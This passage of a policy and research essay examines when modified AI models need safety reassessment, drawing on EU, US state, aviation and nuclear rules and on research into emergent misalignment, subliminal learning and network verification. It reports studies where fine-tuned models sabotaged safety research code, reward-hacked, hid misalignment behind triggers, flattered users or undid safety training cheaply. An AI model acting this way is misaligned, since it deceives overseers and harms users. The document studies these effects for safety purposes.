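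The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of text takes more computation in a bigger network, so a fixed number would have treated large and small models unequally. It expects a modification of this size to change the risk in ways the original developer could not have foreseen. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit because most people who adapt a model will not become providers.

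### "Substantial" changes in the AI Act and in American law

The AI Act has another test for complete products in sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 3(23), a change made after the product goes on the market is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the product's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The provider must put a substantially modified product through a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the requirements. Changes planned in the original assessment can therefore be made without a new one.

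This will be awkward for companies that build such products on another developer's language model. When that developer retires the model, the company has to switch to the successor, and it may know only that the successor is newer and scores better. The product still screens job applicants, so its intended purpose is the same. Whether the switch affects compliance depends on things such as accuracy and robustness, which the company can only measure by testing, so it has to do much of the reassessment to find out whether one is required.

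California's SB 53, which the legislature passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). New York's RAISE Act has the same wording, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and the same computing threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

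Neither New York nor California makes a developer wait for approval of a modified model. Both require the developer to publish information when it has "substantially" modified one. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a large developer's safety framework in New York must cover how the developer decides when it has modified a model enough to require disclosure. California asks for the same thing. The FAA defines a major change itself and lets the manufacturer apply the definition, whereas in these two states the developer also writes the definition.

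There is a reasonable case for letting a company define when its modified model must be assessed again. Legislators would probably have chosen a number that became outdated, and a written definition at least gives outsiders something to hold the company to. But a company can keep its definition vague without breaking its own rule.

Computing thresholds miss models distilled from a frontier model. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also covered these models if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final law instead adopts California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

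### Triggers that developers set for themselves

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and also every three months. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computation, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. The three-month interval was meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning, tools and prompting, which can make a model more capable without a large training run.

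In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote this as a test of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model counted as notably more capable if its results on automated tests in risky subjects corresponded to four times the effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic said it measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it doubled the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed testing.

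This version measured the increase from the last model assessed, so two successive threefold increases would amount to a ninefold increase and set off the trigger, even though neither would do so alone.

Anthropic applied the test to Claude Opus 4.1, which it released eleven weeks after Opus 4. In an addendum to the Opus 4 system card (the safety report published with a release), it concluded that the new version met neither criterion, so the policy required no further testing. Anthropic ran a set of automated tests anyway.

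Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced both triggers. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models and safeguards together. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it publishes an explanation of how the new model affects the report's analysis. This is close to a delta safety case, and it suits Anthropic's pace of releases better than fully assessing each model separately would. But the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable", so more depends on Anthropic's judgment than before.

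The other two large developers have moved the same way. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead lists the kinds of release it covers. These include every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and new deployment conditions, such as publishing the parameters, under which the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. They also include incremental updates and distilled models that bring "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. OpenAI can apply that last criterion only after some testing, because it has to measure a gain to know whether it is unexpected.

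The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version requires a risk assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the same model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

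### Retrained networks in aircraft and cars

The European body EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE are jointly drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aircraft. It concentrates on networks that engineers train before installation and then freeze. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) does not cover networks that keep learning in service. EASA wants companies to keep the training data and the trained model under the same kind of version control as ordinary software, with recorded baselines and a formal process for changes. A retrained network is therefore a changed item, even if its parameters have barely changed, and the company has to justify it again.

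EASA also asks for an analysis of how stable the training process is, meaning how much the trained network would vary if the engineers altered some of the data or started from different random numbers. If these small changes produce much the same network every time, the company has some reason to expect that retraining with a few more examples will too. Otherwise, everything the network does needs to be reassessed after even a modest change in the data.

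For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the approach of ISO 26262 to components that use AI. Carmakers monitor how the component performs on the road, and when they retrain it, they verify and validate it again and update the argument for its safety. As with ISO 26262, no authority has to approve the change.

These standards largely avoid the question of how big a change must be before it counts, because any retraining counts. This is practical because the network has one job, such as recognising a runway, within conditions that engineers have listed in advance. Rerunning its whole test set may take only hours. There is no such list for a language model, and a full evaluation for the gravest risks needs outside specialists and, for most risks and methods, about 20 working days by the Code's estimate. If every adjustment required a full assessment, developers would either stop making small safety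 fixes or stop taking the assessments seriously.

### Testing the triggers against real changes

Computation is the easiest trigger to apply. A company has to budget for a large training run, so it knows how much computation it will use before training starts, and a regulator can check the estimate. Heavy use of computation is a decent sign that a developer has made a new and more powerful model, but the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for capability, and it becomes outdated quickly. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers. They urged the Commission to consider thresholds that involve capability.

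Computation is a much worse guide to modifications. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The computation this took would fall far below any threshold based on a third of the original computation.

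The one-third rule determines who has a provider's duties. The Code addresses attacks that take little compute by requiring the original developer's safeguards to withstand fine-tuning. This works while the developer controls the model's parameters and can refuse a customer's training job, but it works badly once anyone can download the parameters.

Benchmarks test the model itself, so they can reveal a gain that came from a clever method and very little computation. But they mostly measure what a model can do, and some of the worst changes are in what it tends to do. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its evaluations and trials with a small group of users had looked good. Some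 expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery.

The Code would catch a change like this only through its condition about known differences between the models, if at all. It is unclear whether a few testers' unease counts as a known difference, and a company close to a launch may convince itself that it doesn't.

Benchmarks can also understate how much more capable a new model is. If the reference model already answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, a far more capable successor can answer only two more. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately do badly, so the Code requires evaluators to use methods that make this less likely.

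Elapsed time is the only one of the four triggers that accounts for changes outside the model. Users discover better prompts and other companies build better tools, so a model can do more than it could when its developer assessed it, even if its parameters haven't changed. The Code's six-monthly updates serve some of this purpose, but a developer can skip them if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, which it may not know without checking.

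Reassessing models every six months is also too slow for the current pace of releases. All three Mythos versions came out within six months, and in Anthropic's tests the last reached outside its sandbox far less often than the first. A six-month schedule would have missed this improvement, and it would also have missed an equally large change for the worse.

The remaining trigger is the developer's own judgment. It lets the developer weigh everything at once, and it is the only trigger that could have led OpenAI to act on the GPT-4o testers' unease, but it is also the easiest for a developer to apply in its own favor. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no system card, on the ground that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, although it was promoting the model as better than GPT-4o at coding. The classification may well have been right, but outsiders could not easily check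 it without a system card.

The Code's conditions have a similar flaw, because they refer to differences that the developer knows about or could reasonably foresee. A company that studies its new model closely will find more differences than one that doesn't, which makes the exemption harder to claim. The words "reasonably foresee" and the duty to explain the claim to the AI Office limit how far a careless company can benefit. But the AI Office would still be reading the company's own account of its model, as the NRC's inspectors did with Edison's evaluation at San Onofre.

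## Tracing what a change can affect

Whether a change is major, significant or materially riskier depends on what it affects, so someone has to work that out before the change can be classified properly. For conventional software, engineers do this with a change impact analysis, which depends on records linking each requirement to the code that implements it. No such records exist for a neural network's parameters. Researchers have also found that training can change a language model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training examples.

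### Impact analysis in aviation

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49, 2017) told the agency's staff how to approve airborne software. It listed ten kinds of analysis for engineers to carry out where relevant.

| Analysis | What engineers check |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Which requirements, design elements, code and tests the change touches |
| Memory margin | Whether the computer still has enough spare memory |
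| Timing margin | Whether every task still finishes in its allotted time |
| Data flow | Whether the change alters the data that components pass to one another |
| Control flow | Whether components still run one another in the right order |
| Input and output | Whether the data connections and hardware interfaces can carry the load |
| Development environment | Whether a new compiler, setting or tool could alter the program |
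| Operational characteristics | Whether changes to limits, filters or error handling do harm |
| Maintenance requirements | Whether the aircraft needs new or different mandatory checks |
| Partitioning | Whether the barriers that keep one component from disturbing another still hold |

Under the order, a change might also harm safety if it left less than 5% of the memory or input/output capacity spare, or less than 10% of the processing time. It might also harm safety if it disturbed the connections between components so much that engineers had to redo more than half of the coverage analysis, the record of which code the tests exercise.

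FAA staff could not use the number of changed lines to decide whether a change was minor. A one-character edit to an alarm limit can matter more than a thousand new lines in a maintenance log. The European Commission's threshold for modified AI models, a third of the original training computation, is a similar measure to a line count.

For older systems, the order counted software as unaffected if it had not changed and, according to analyses of control flow, data flow, memory and timing, the change did not affect it. Unaffected software could keep its existing approval. If a component had not been edited but was affected by the change, engineers had to rerun the tests of its requirements and check its connections to other components, but they might not have to measure again how thoroughly the tests covered its internal code.

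The FAA deleted this chapter in March 2018 to avoid duplicating or conflicting with newer documents, according to its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018). The main replacement is the FAA's list of best practices in AC 00-69 (2017), which doesn't mention memory margins, timing margins or partitioning under impact analysis. Engineers still have to verify timing and memory use under DO-178C, so most of the work remains. But the percentages in the deleted chapter gave reviewers a definite standard to hold companies to, and AC 00-69 contains no percentages or equivalent standard.

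Engineers also do impact analysis for whole aircraft systems. The engineering society SAE published its ARP4754B guidelines in December 2023. According to *ARP4754B Explained* by Jama Software, which sells requirements-tracking software, an impact analysis must now put each element into one of four categories: Unmodified and Unaffected, Affected, Modified, or New. The amount of development work depends on the category. The FAA still formally recognises only the previous edition, although EASA has accepted the new one for some kinds of aircraft and equipment.

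The angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX show how easily engineers can put something in the first category by mistake. MCAS made a false reading from these sensors much more dangerous, but an analysis that only followed data downstream from MCAS would still have put them in that category. The FAA's old chapter offered a way to catch this, since its examples of adverse effects included changes to the hazards in the system safety assessment and to the severity of failures. Engineers would have had to reconsider what happens when each input is wrong, as well as trace where each output goes.

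### Cars and nuclear power stations

The change management clause in Part 8 of ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*), the standard for vehicle electronics, lists the stages as submitting, analysing, evaluating, implementing and documenting a change request. Each request has an identifier, a reason, an exact description and a note of the version it would alter. The analysis identifies the documents and components that the change would affect, the other companies involved and the possible effect on safety. Authorised people then accept, reject or postpone the request.

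Engineers find the items a change affects by following the links between them. Eclipse S-CORE's *Impact Analysis Template*, from an open-source project that develops software for cars, tells engineers to use the existing links between requirements, architecture and implementation. Synopsys' *Change Management with Impact Analysis During Safety-Critical IP and SoC Development*, from a supplier of chip designs, adds that they must consider the setting in which a modified or reused element will operate, because an unchanged part may no longer meet its safety requirements in a new setting.

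ISO (2011) required only the modifications to follow the new standard when carmakers changed a system that was on the market before the standard existed. For anything more than a minor change to old flight software, the FAA's order applied the newer standard to the changed components and to those the change affected. The FAA's approach requires more work, but it protects better against changes that cause trouble elsewhere.

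Nuclear regulators are stricter in several ways. IEC 60880, the international standard for software in the most critical reactor systems, contains procedures for requesting and making changes, including after delivery, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 60880* (2009). The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes a common position, agreed with other countries' regulators, that adds to the standard. A company must analyse how each change affects safety, document that it made the change correctly, and have independent people review and approve it.

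Under the common position, the impact analysis lists every software part and data item that the change affects, and shows how far the software still meets its requirements. Engineers must pay particular attention to the interfaces between modified and unmodified software. The regulators draw no distinction between major and minor changes to safety systems, because a mistake in a minor change could also affect safety. They recommend making one software change at a time unless the changes are independent. Once there is fuel in the reactor, they recommend making only one change at a time on a safety system. If something goes wrong, the engineers know which change to suspect. A new version of a language model usually combines new training data, new training methods and new filters, so its developer may not know which one caused a problem.

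The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* endorses the 2004 edition of the standard IEEE 1012, with some exceptions. Under this standard, when somebody proposes a change, the people who check the software work out which of their completed checks the change undermines and plan to repeat them.

### From a changed requirement to the tests

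In the imaginary flight computer from the first section, for example, the altitude reading sometimes froze when two sensors disagreed. Suppose the original requirement was to keep the last good altitude whenever the sensors differed by more than 200 feet. The company replaces it with a requirement to use whichever sensor is closer to the last good value and to turn on a warning flag.

The engineers look up the old requirement in their records, which link it to a design element called sensor selection and link that element to one routine in the code. The routine's output goes to the autopilot and to an alert that sounds when the aircraft strays from its assigned altitude. A second record links each requirement to its tests, and the engineers use it to find the tests for everything they have marked. ONR's common position recommends a matrix for this record. ARP4754B's categories are meant for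 aircraft systems, but they also work for these smaller pieces.

| Item | How the engineers reached it | Category | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor-selection routine | It implements the changed requirement | Modified | Rerun its tests and check that they cover all the new code |
| Warning flag | The changed requirement calls for it | New | Write and run new tests |
| Autopilot's altitude hold | It reads the altitude | Affected | Rerun the tests of its requirements and its connection to the routine |
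| Altitude alert | It reads the altitude | Affected | The same |
| Radio tuning | No link leads to it | Unmodified and Unaffected | Ask for credit for the old evidence |

Some of the old tests check that the altitude freezes, so the engineers have to rewrite them, or correct software will fail. They must also check that the radio tuning is separate. The new routine takes a little longer. If all the tasks share a 20-millisecond cycle and their total time rises from 16.4 milliseconds to 16.8, that leaves 3.2 milliseconds (16%) spare. This is above the 10% in the FAA's old chapter, so the radio tuning still has time to run.

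The analysis also finds a serious problem for the autopilot, which estimates the rate of climb by comparing successive altitudes. Before the change, a frozen reading made the estimate zero, which did little harm for a second. Now the altitude can jump by 200 feet when the routine switches sensors. If that happens within one 20-millisecond cycle, the autopilot calculates a climb of 10,000 feet per second. The sensor routine would pass a test on its own, because it meets its requirement. The engineers notice the jump because they followed a data link to the autopilot. They smooth the switch between sensors and, because this is another change, repeat the analysis.

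This depends on keeping the links up to date. Jama warns that a spreadsheet of links can look complete while some are out of date. Its own product marks every item downstream of a changed requirement as "suspect" until someone reviews it. Even in ordinary software, an impact analysis is only as reliable as these records. Boeing's certification documents for MCAS, for example, fell behind the design.

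### Why a network's parameters have no such links

Suppose a developer requires its model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer can write down this requirement and link it to a set of test questions. But there is no design element or routine between the requirement and the questions, because nobody wrote a refusal routine or assigned any parameters to refusing. Training adjusted all the parameters together on a very large number of examples, most of them about something else. An engineer can list every parameter that fine-tuning changed, and by exactly how much, without knowing which requirements the changes affect.

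A fine-tuned model could pass several of the FAA's ten analyses even if it had started giving dangerous advice. It has the same number of parameters as before, so it uses the same memory. It does the same amount of arithmetic for each word, so its timing is about the same. The program that runs the network and its connections to other software haven't changed either. The data flow analysis would show that the change could affect every answer, because nearly every parameter takes part in producing each one. Some large networks use only some of their parameters for each word, but the network itself selects them, and training can change that selection too.

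The developer would therefore have to mark all of the model's behaviour as Affected under the four categories, and no set of tests could cover all of it. Researchers are trying to recover some of the missing links by model diffing, which compares the internal workings of the old and new networks.

Developers could do without these links if the effects of training stayed close to its subject, but the experiments below show that this is unsafe to assume as a general rule. If it were safe, a developer that trained a model on cookery would need new tests only on cookery and could carry over its earlier results on chemical weapons. There is some evidence, however, that the effects are partly predictable.

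### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

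On eight such questions, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions that the researchers chose in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was 6%.

The researchers also trained models on two other sets of examples, and neither did harm. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code as the harmful set, but the user explained that it was for a computer security class. A developer who inspected only the assistant's answers in the training data could not have distinguished this set from the harmful one. Someone doing an impact analysis of the harmful set would reasonably have rerun the coding and security tests, but would have had no reason to ask the model about ruling the world.

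A later paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of advice made the model significantly misaligned, and more so than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, and a reviewer is more likely to miss subtle errors in the training data.

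*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a replication of the original experiment on GPT-4o with six sets of tests. Deception increased most, by 23.1 percentage points. Errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, rose by 19.5 points, and misalignment on the researchers' own test rose by 13.4 points. The researchers then trained open models ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of −0.60, even after allowing for size. Part of this may be arithmetic, since a model that starts with a poor score has less room to get worse. Even so, a baseline's good safety score is no evidence that the model will stay safe after further training.

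A developer might reach this result without meaning to train on bad examples. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on some of the company's real coding tasks. The researchers had made the model aware of ways to cheat on the tasks, and it learned to use them. It then behaved badly in other ways, such as sabotaging the code for a safety research project in 12% of trials. After ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts, the model did well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working on tasks by itself.

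### Effects that appear only in some contexts

The Anthropic result raises the further difficulty that the usual tests may miss the effects. Betley and colleagues had deliberately produced such hidden effects in one version of their experiment, in which the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a particular marker. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent.

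It can also happen by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, which is much closer to how a developer's training data might look if some bad examples slipped in. On standard tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned whatever the proportion of insecure code. When it was given a standing instruction that it was working on code, it gave more misaligned answers as that proportion rose. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern.

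This weakens the case for approving a successor on the grounds that it scores as well as its baseline. Both models could get perfect scores on the standard tests while one of them was dangerous in a setting the tests did not include. A sensible precaution is to repeat each safety test in settings that resemble the new training data. The data can therefore help the assessor decide where to look, even though the harm can appear on quite different subjects.

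### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is harder to catch, because reading the training examples would not reveal it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and trained another copy, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

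They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to open questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from well-behaved teachers.

The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student came from the same starting model. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this.

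Suppose the starting model has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + d, where d is a small shift that produced the trait. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about Jd, where J is the table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. Now train the student, which also starts at θ, to imitate the teacher's outputs by reducing the squared difference between them. One small training step moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

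dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves toward the teacher whenever the two models' outputs differ. This holds for any input, including a request for random numbers. If the student had a different starting point, a different table would replace its Jᵀ, and the result could be positive or negative. The proof covers one small step, while real training takes many, so it explains why the trait can pass from teacher to student but not how strongly it will.

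Successive versions of a commercial model often share a starting point, and developers commonly train new models on text from old ones, so the condition may hold often. The researchers found that traits passed in both directions between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, probably because the two models had a common starting point despite their different names. An impact analysis for a language model should therefore record which model produced each batch of training data and where that model came from. This resembles the FAA's item on the development environment, under which engineers check the compiler as well as the program. It is also one of the few links a developer can keep track of, since it only has to write the information down.

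### Safety lost to harmless training

The paper in which Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples also contains the earliest well-known evidence of this kind. They fine-tuned the model on ordinary instruction-following data that contained nothing deliberately harmful, then tested it on 330 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on one popular data set, the share of requests that got the most harmful kind of answer rose from about 5% to a little over 30%. For Llama 2, an open model from Meta, it rose from under 1% to about 16%. A customer who fine-tuned a model to be more helpful could make it less safe without knowing.

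Researchers have since learned more about why this happens and which data cause it. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for harmless examples that affect a model's parameters or internal activity much as harmful ones do. Llama 2 complied with more than 70% of harmful requests after training on 100 such examples, compared with less than 20% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics problems, which a reviewer would be unlikely to flag.

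A second paper from Qi's group, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), offers an explanation. Safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, and the model then continues as it began, whether refusing or helping. Further training can easily shift those opening words. In experiments, limiting that shift preserved much more of the safety training. These results come from models released in 2023, and newer models may react quite differently, but they suggest that some of the spread has an identifiable cause and that a developer can reduce it.

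### Narrow, predictable and reversible effects

There is also a good deal of evidence that distant effects are limited. Even in the original insecure-code experiment, the model answered most questions normally. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a 2025 study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, after training on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* itself trained each open model twice with different random settings, and distinguished models that became significantly misaligned both times from those that did so only once. A developer that runs the training once and sees no harm may therefore have been lucky. The training stability analysis that EASA wants for networks in aircraft would help, because it measures how much the result varies between runs.

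Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the harm was broad but uneven across test questions. They could partly predict how well aligned the model's answer to each question would be after the narrow training from its internal activity on that question beforehand. If this holds up, a developer could work out in advance which questions a planned change was most likely to affect, which is roughly what an impact analysis is for, but only among the questions it had thought of. They also tried different training schedules, but found none that taught the narrow task equally well and left the model clearly better aligned in general.

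Some of the damage is reversible. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour on the tests. Another method, steering, adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity while it runs and leaves the parameters unchanged. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Two versions of steering toward honesty cut this to 24.2% and 20.8%. The training had also lowered the model's score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%. The steered model was more honest on that test than the original but gave far more misaligned answers, so an assessor could not have treated it as the original model restored.

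The results on mixed data are a reason for caution about repairs that look complete. In those experiments, harmless examples made the misalignment disappear from the standard tests, but it remained in coding contexts. Retraining on harmless examples could conceivably do the same. A developer that knows what the bad examples were about can test the repaired model in that context. But if subtly wrong car-maintenance advice got into the training data unnoticed, the developer would have no particular reason to test the model on cars.

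## Comparing the old and new networks directly

An assessor who cannot trace a requirement to particular parameters can still compare the two networks directly. One approach, formal verification, produces mathematical proofs, but so far only about networks far smaller than a language model. The other, model diffing, works on language models and gives clues about what has changed, but it cannot prove that anything has stayed the same.

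### Verified properties

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. In the networks that researchers usually verify, a neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the results and, if the total is negative, replaces it with zero. Engineers call this last step a ReLU.

A verified property is a proven statement that every input in a stated set produces an output in a stated safe set. ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks with 300 neurons each, advises pilots on avoiding other aircraft. One of its properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. A tester can check this in thousands of situations, but a proof covers every situation in the stated range.

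To see how a proof works, take a network with one input x, one hidden neuron h, one output y and two weights:

h = max(0, 2x)

y = 3h

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and y is safe up to 7. Then 2x lies between −2 and 2, so h lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 6. The output is therefore safe for every possible x.

In a larger network, this method doesn't track how the neurons depend on one another, so the ranges widen at each layer until they include unsafe outputs that no real input could produce. The verifier (the program that searches for the proof) then splits the problem into cases, such as one where a particular neuron's total is negative and one where it isn't, and tries again. With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases. The first attempts to verify ACAS Xu took seconds to days per property, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural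 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Having to repeat this work after every round of retraining gives engineers a good reason to reuse the old proof.

### Reusing the old proof

Suppose retraining changes the small network's weights from 2 and 3 to 2.1 and 2.9. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, keep the ranges from the old proof and check each layer of the new network against them separately. Verifiers tend to record wider ranges than necessary, so say the old proof allowed h to be anywhere from 0 to 2.3. The new first layer gives values from 0 to 2.1, which are within that range. The new second layer turns the whole range from 0 to 2.3 into outputs from 0 to 6.67, still below 7. The two checks are independent, so they could run at the same time.

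If one layer's values no longer fit inside their old range, the verifier carries the wider range forward and checks whether it fits inside the old range at a later layer. If it never does, the engineers have to verify the whole network again.

Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car that followed a track using a camera. They fine-tuned the car's network repeatedly and verified each new version. This took 4% to 9% of the original time in three cases and 38% in the fourth, because the original proof there had been quick. These figures slightly overstate the time saved, since they count only the slowest of the checks running in parallel. The researchers verified only the last part of the network, because verification tools couldn't handle the layers that process the image. The proof covered a range of internal values recorded on the track, so it could not guarantee how the car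 would respond to a new kind of picture.

Two later methods go further. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents a tool called FANC, which takes a range of values at a middle layer of the old network and widens it until the property would fail. FANC adjusts this range to suit the new network, then verifies the new network only as far as that layer. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called IVAN, which records how the verifier split the old problem into cases. IVAN starts the new proof from those splits, discarding the ones that helped least. On one property, this reduced the verification time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

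The 2023 paper also contains a theorem about how far a network's last layer can change before the old splits might stop working, provided no other layer changes. The limit is roughly the margin by which the property held, divided by the largest signal that can reach the last layer. In the two-weight network, the margin was 7 − 6 = 1 and h was at most 2, so the last weight could move by up to 0.5. Raising it from 3 to 3.5 would bring the output to exactly 7. A regulator could approve a tolerance like this in advance, and the company could then adjust that weight within it without a new proof. But fine-tuning usually changes many layers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

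### Bounding the difference

Engineers can also try to prove that the new network's output is always close to the old one's. Working out each network's output range separately and subtracting gives bounds too loose to show this, because it allows for the two networks receiving different inputs. The old output lies between 0 and 6 and the new one between 0 and 6.09, so this method shows only that the difference is between −6 and 6.09.

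Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, solved this by going through both networks together, one layer at a time, and keeping track of the difference. Write h′ and y′ for the new network's values. For any x between −1 and 1, h′ exceeds h by between 0 and 0.1. The difference between the outputs is then

y′ − y = 2.9(h′ − h) − 0.1h

The first term lies between 0 and 0.29, and the second between −0.2 and 0, so the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.29. The true difference never exceeds 0.09, so this bound is loose, but it is about 25 times narrower than the previous one. It also shows that the new network keeps the safety property, because the old output never goes above 6 and so the new one never goes above 6.29.

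When Paulsen and colleagues asked existing tools to prove that two identical copies of a network always agree, one ran for hours without an answer and another could not have proved it however long it ran. ReluDiff proved it in under a second. More recent methods use the same idea with shapes that fit the possible values more tightly than simple ranges do. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through an example in which the bound for two identical copies is exactly zero.

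Two networks with nearly identical outputs can still make different decisions, because a tiny change can swap two answers that score almost equally. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) found that tracking the difference between the networks helped to prove bounds over larger sets of inputs, but made it slower to prove that both always choose the same answer. A bound also ties the new network to all of the old one's behaviour, including its faults, so it justifies approving the new network only to the extent that the old one's approval was sound.

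The four main experiments are easiest to compare side by side.

| Work | Change to the network | Networks | Result | Where it struggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Yan | Light fine-tuning | Last layers of a model car's vision network | 4–38% of the original time | Could not verify the image-processing layers |
| Paulsen and colleagues | Rounding the weights | 300 to 4,096 neurons | Proved 745 of 842 bounds; no rival proved more than 413 | 22 of 100 on the largest network when every pixel could vary |
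| Ugare and colleagues (FANC) | Rounding, or deleting the smallest weights | Four small image classifiers | When rounding, typically 1.55 times faster, at best 4.1 | On one network, almost no gain after deleting 70% of the weights |
| Ugare and colleagues (IVAN) | Rounding the weights | 300 to 9,508 neurons | On image classifiers, 2.4 times faster on average, at best 43 | Slower than starting afresh on four of five networks after changing every weight by up to 10% |

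Most of these changes are small. Engineers round weights so that a network needs fewer computing resources, and they want it to behave as before, whereas a developer that trains a model further usually wants to change its behavior. The IVAN researchers believe that randomly altering every weight by even 2% changes a network more than ordinary fine-tuning does, and at that level reusing the old proof still saved time on all five networks. But none of these experiments tested anything like the long reinforcement learning that language models now go through.

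The FANC paper calculates a single number for how far the new network's internal values could differ from the old one's. The time saved by reuse shrank as this number grew, so it can help predict whether reuse would save time. The number takes almost no time to compute, and it would make a better trigger for reassessment than the amount of computation used in training. However, nobody has shown that such a number predicts anything useful for language models.

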